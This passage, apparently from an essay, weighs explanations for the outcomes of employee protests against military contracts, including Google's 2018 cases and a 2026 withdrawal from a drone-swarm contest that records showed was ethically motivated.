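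The six protests differ in at least four ways, so many explanations fit equally well. Both clear successes happened at Google in 2018, so they could reflect a tight labour market, a young cloud business that needed a good reputation, a less demanding government, or the personalities of two or three executives. Signatures also don't show how many people felt responsible. Some Google employees may have felt as strongly as Liguori but stayed because of a visa or a mortgage.

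No petition preceded Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest, and its official explanation did not mention ethics. Memories of Maven may have influenced the reviewers, or they may simply have thought the project was wrong. This is the only military project that Google is known to have refused on ethical grounds in 2026, and if Bloomberg had not obtained the records, the withdrawal would have appeared to result from a shortage of engineers.
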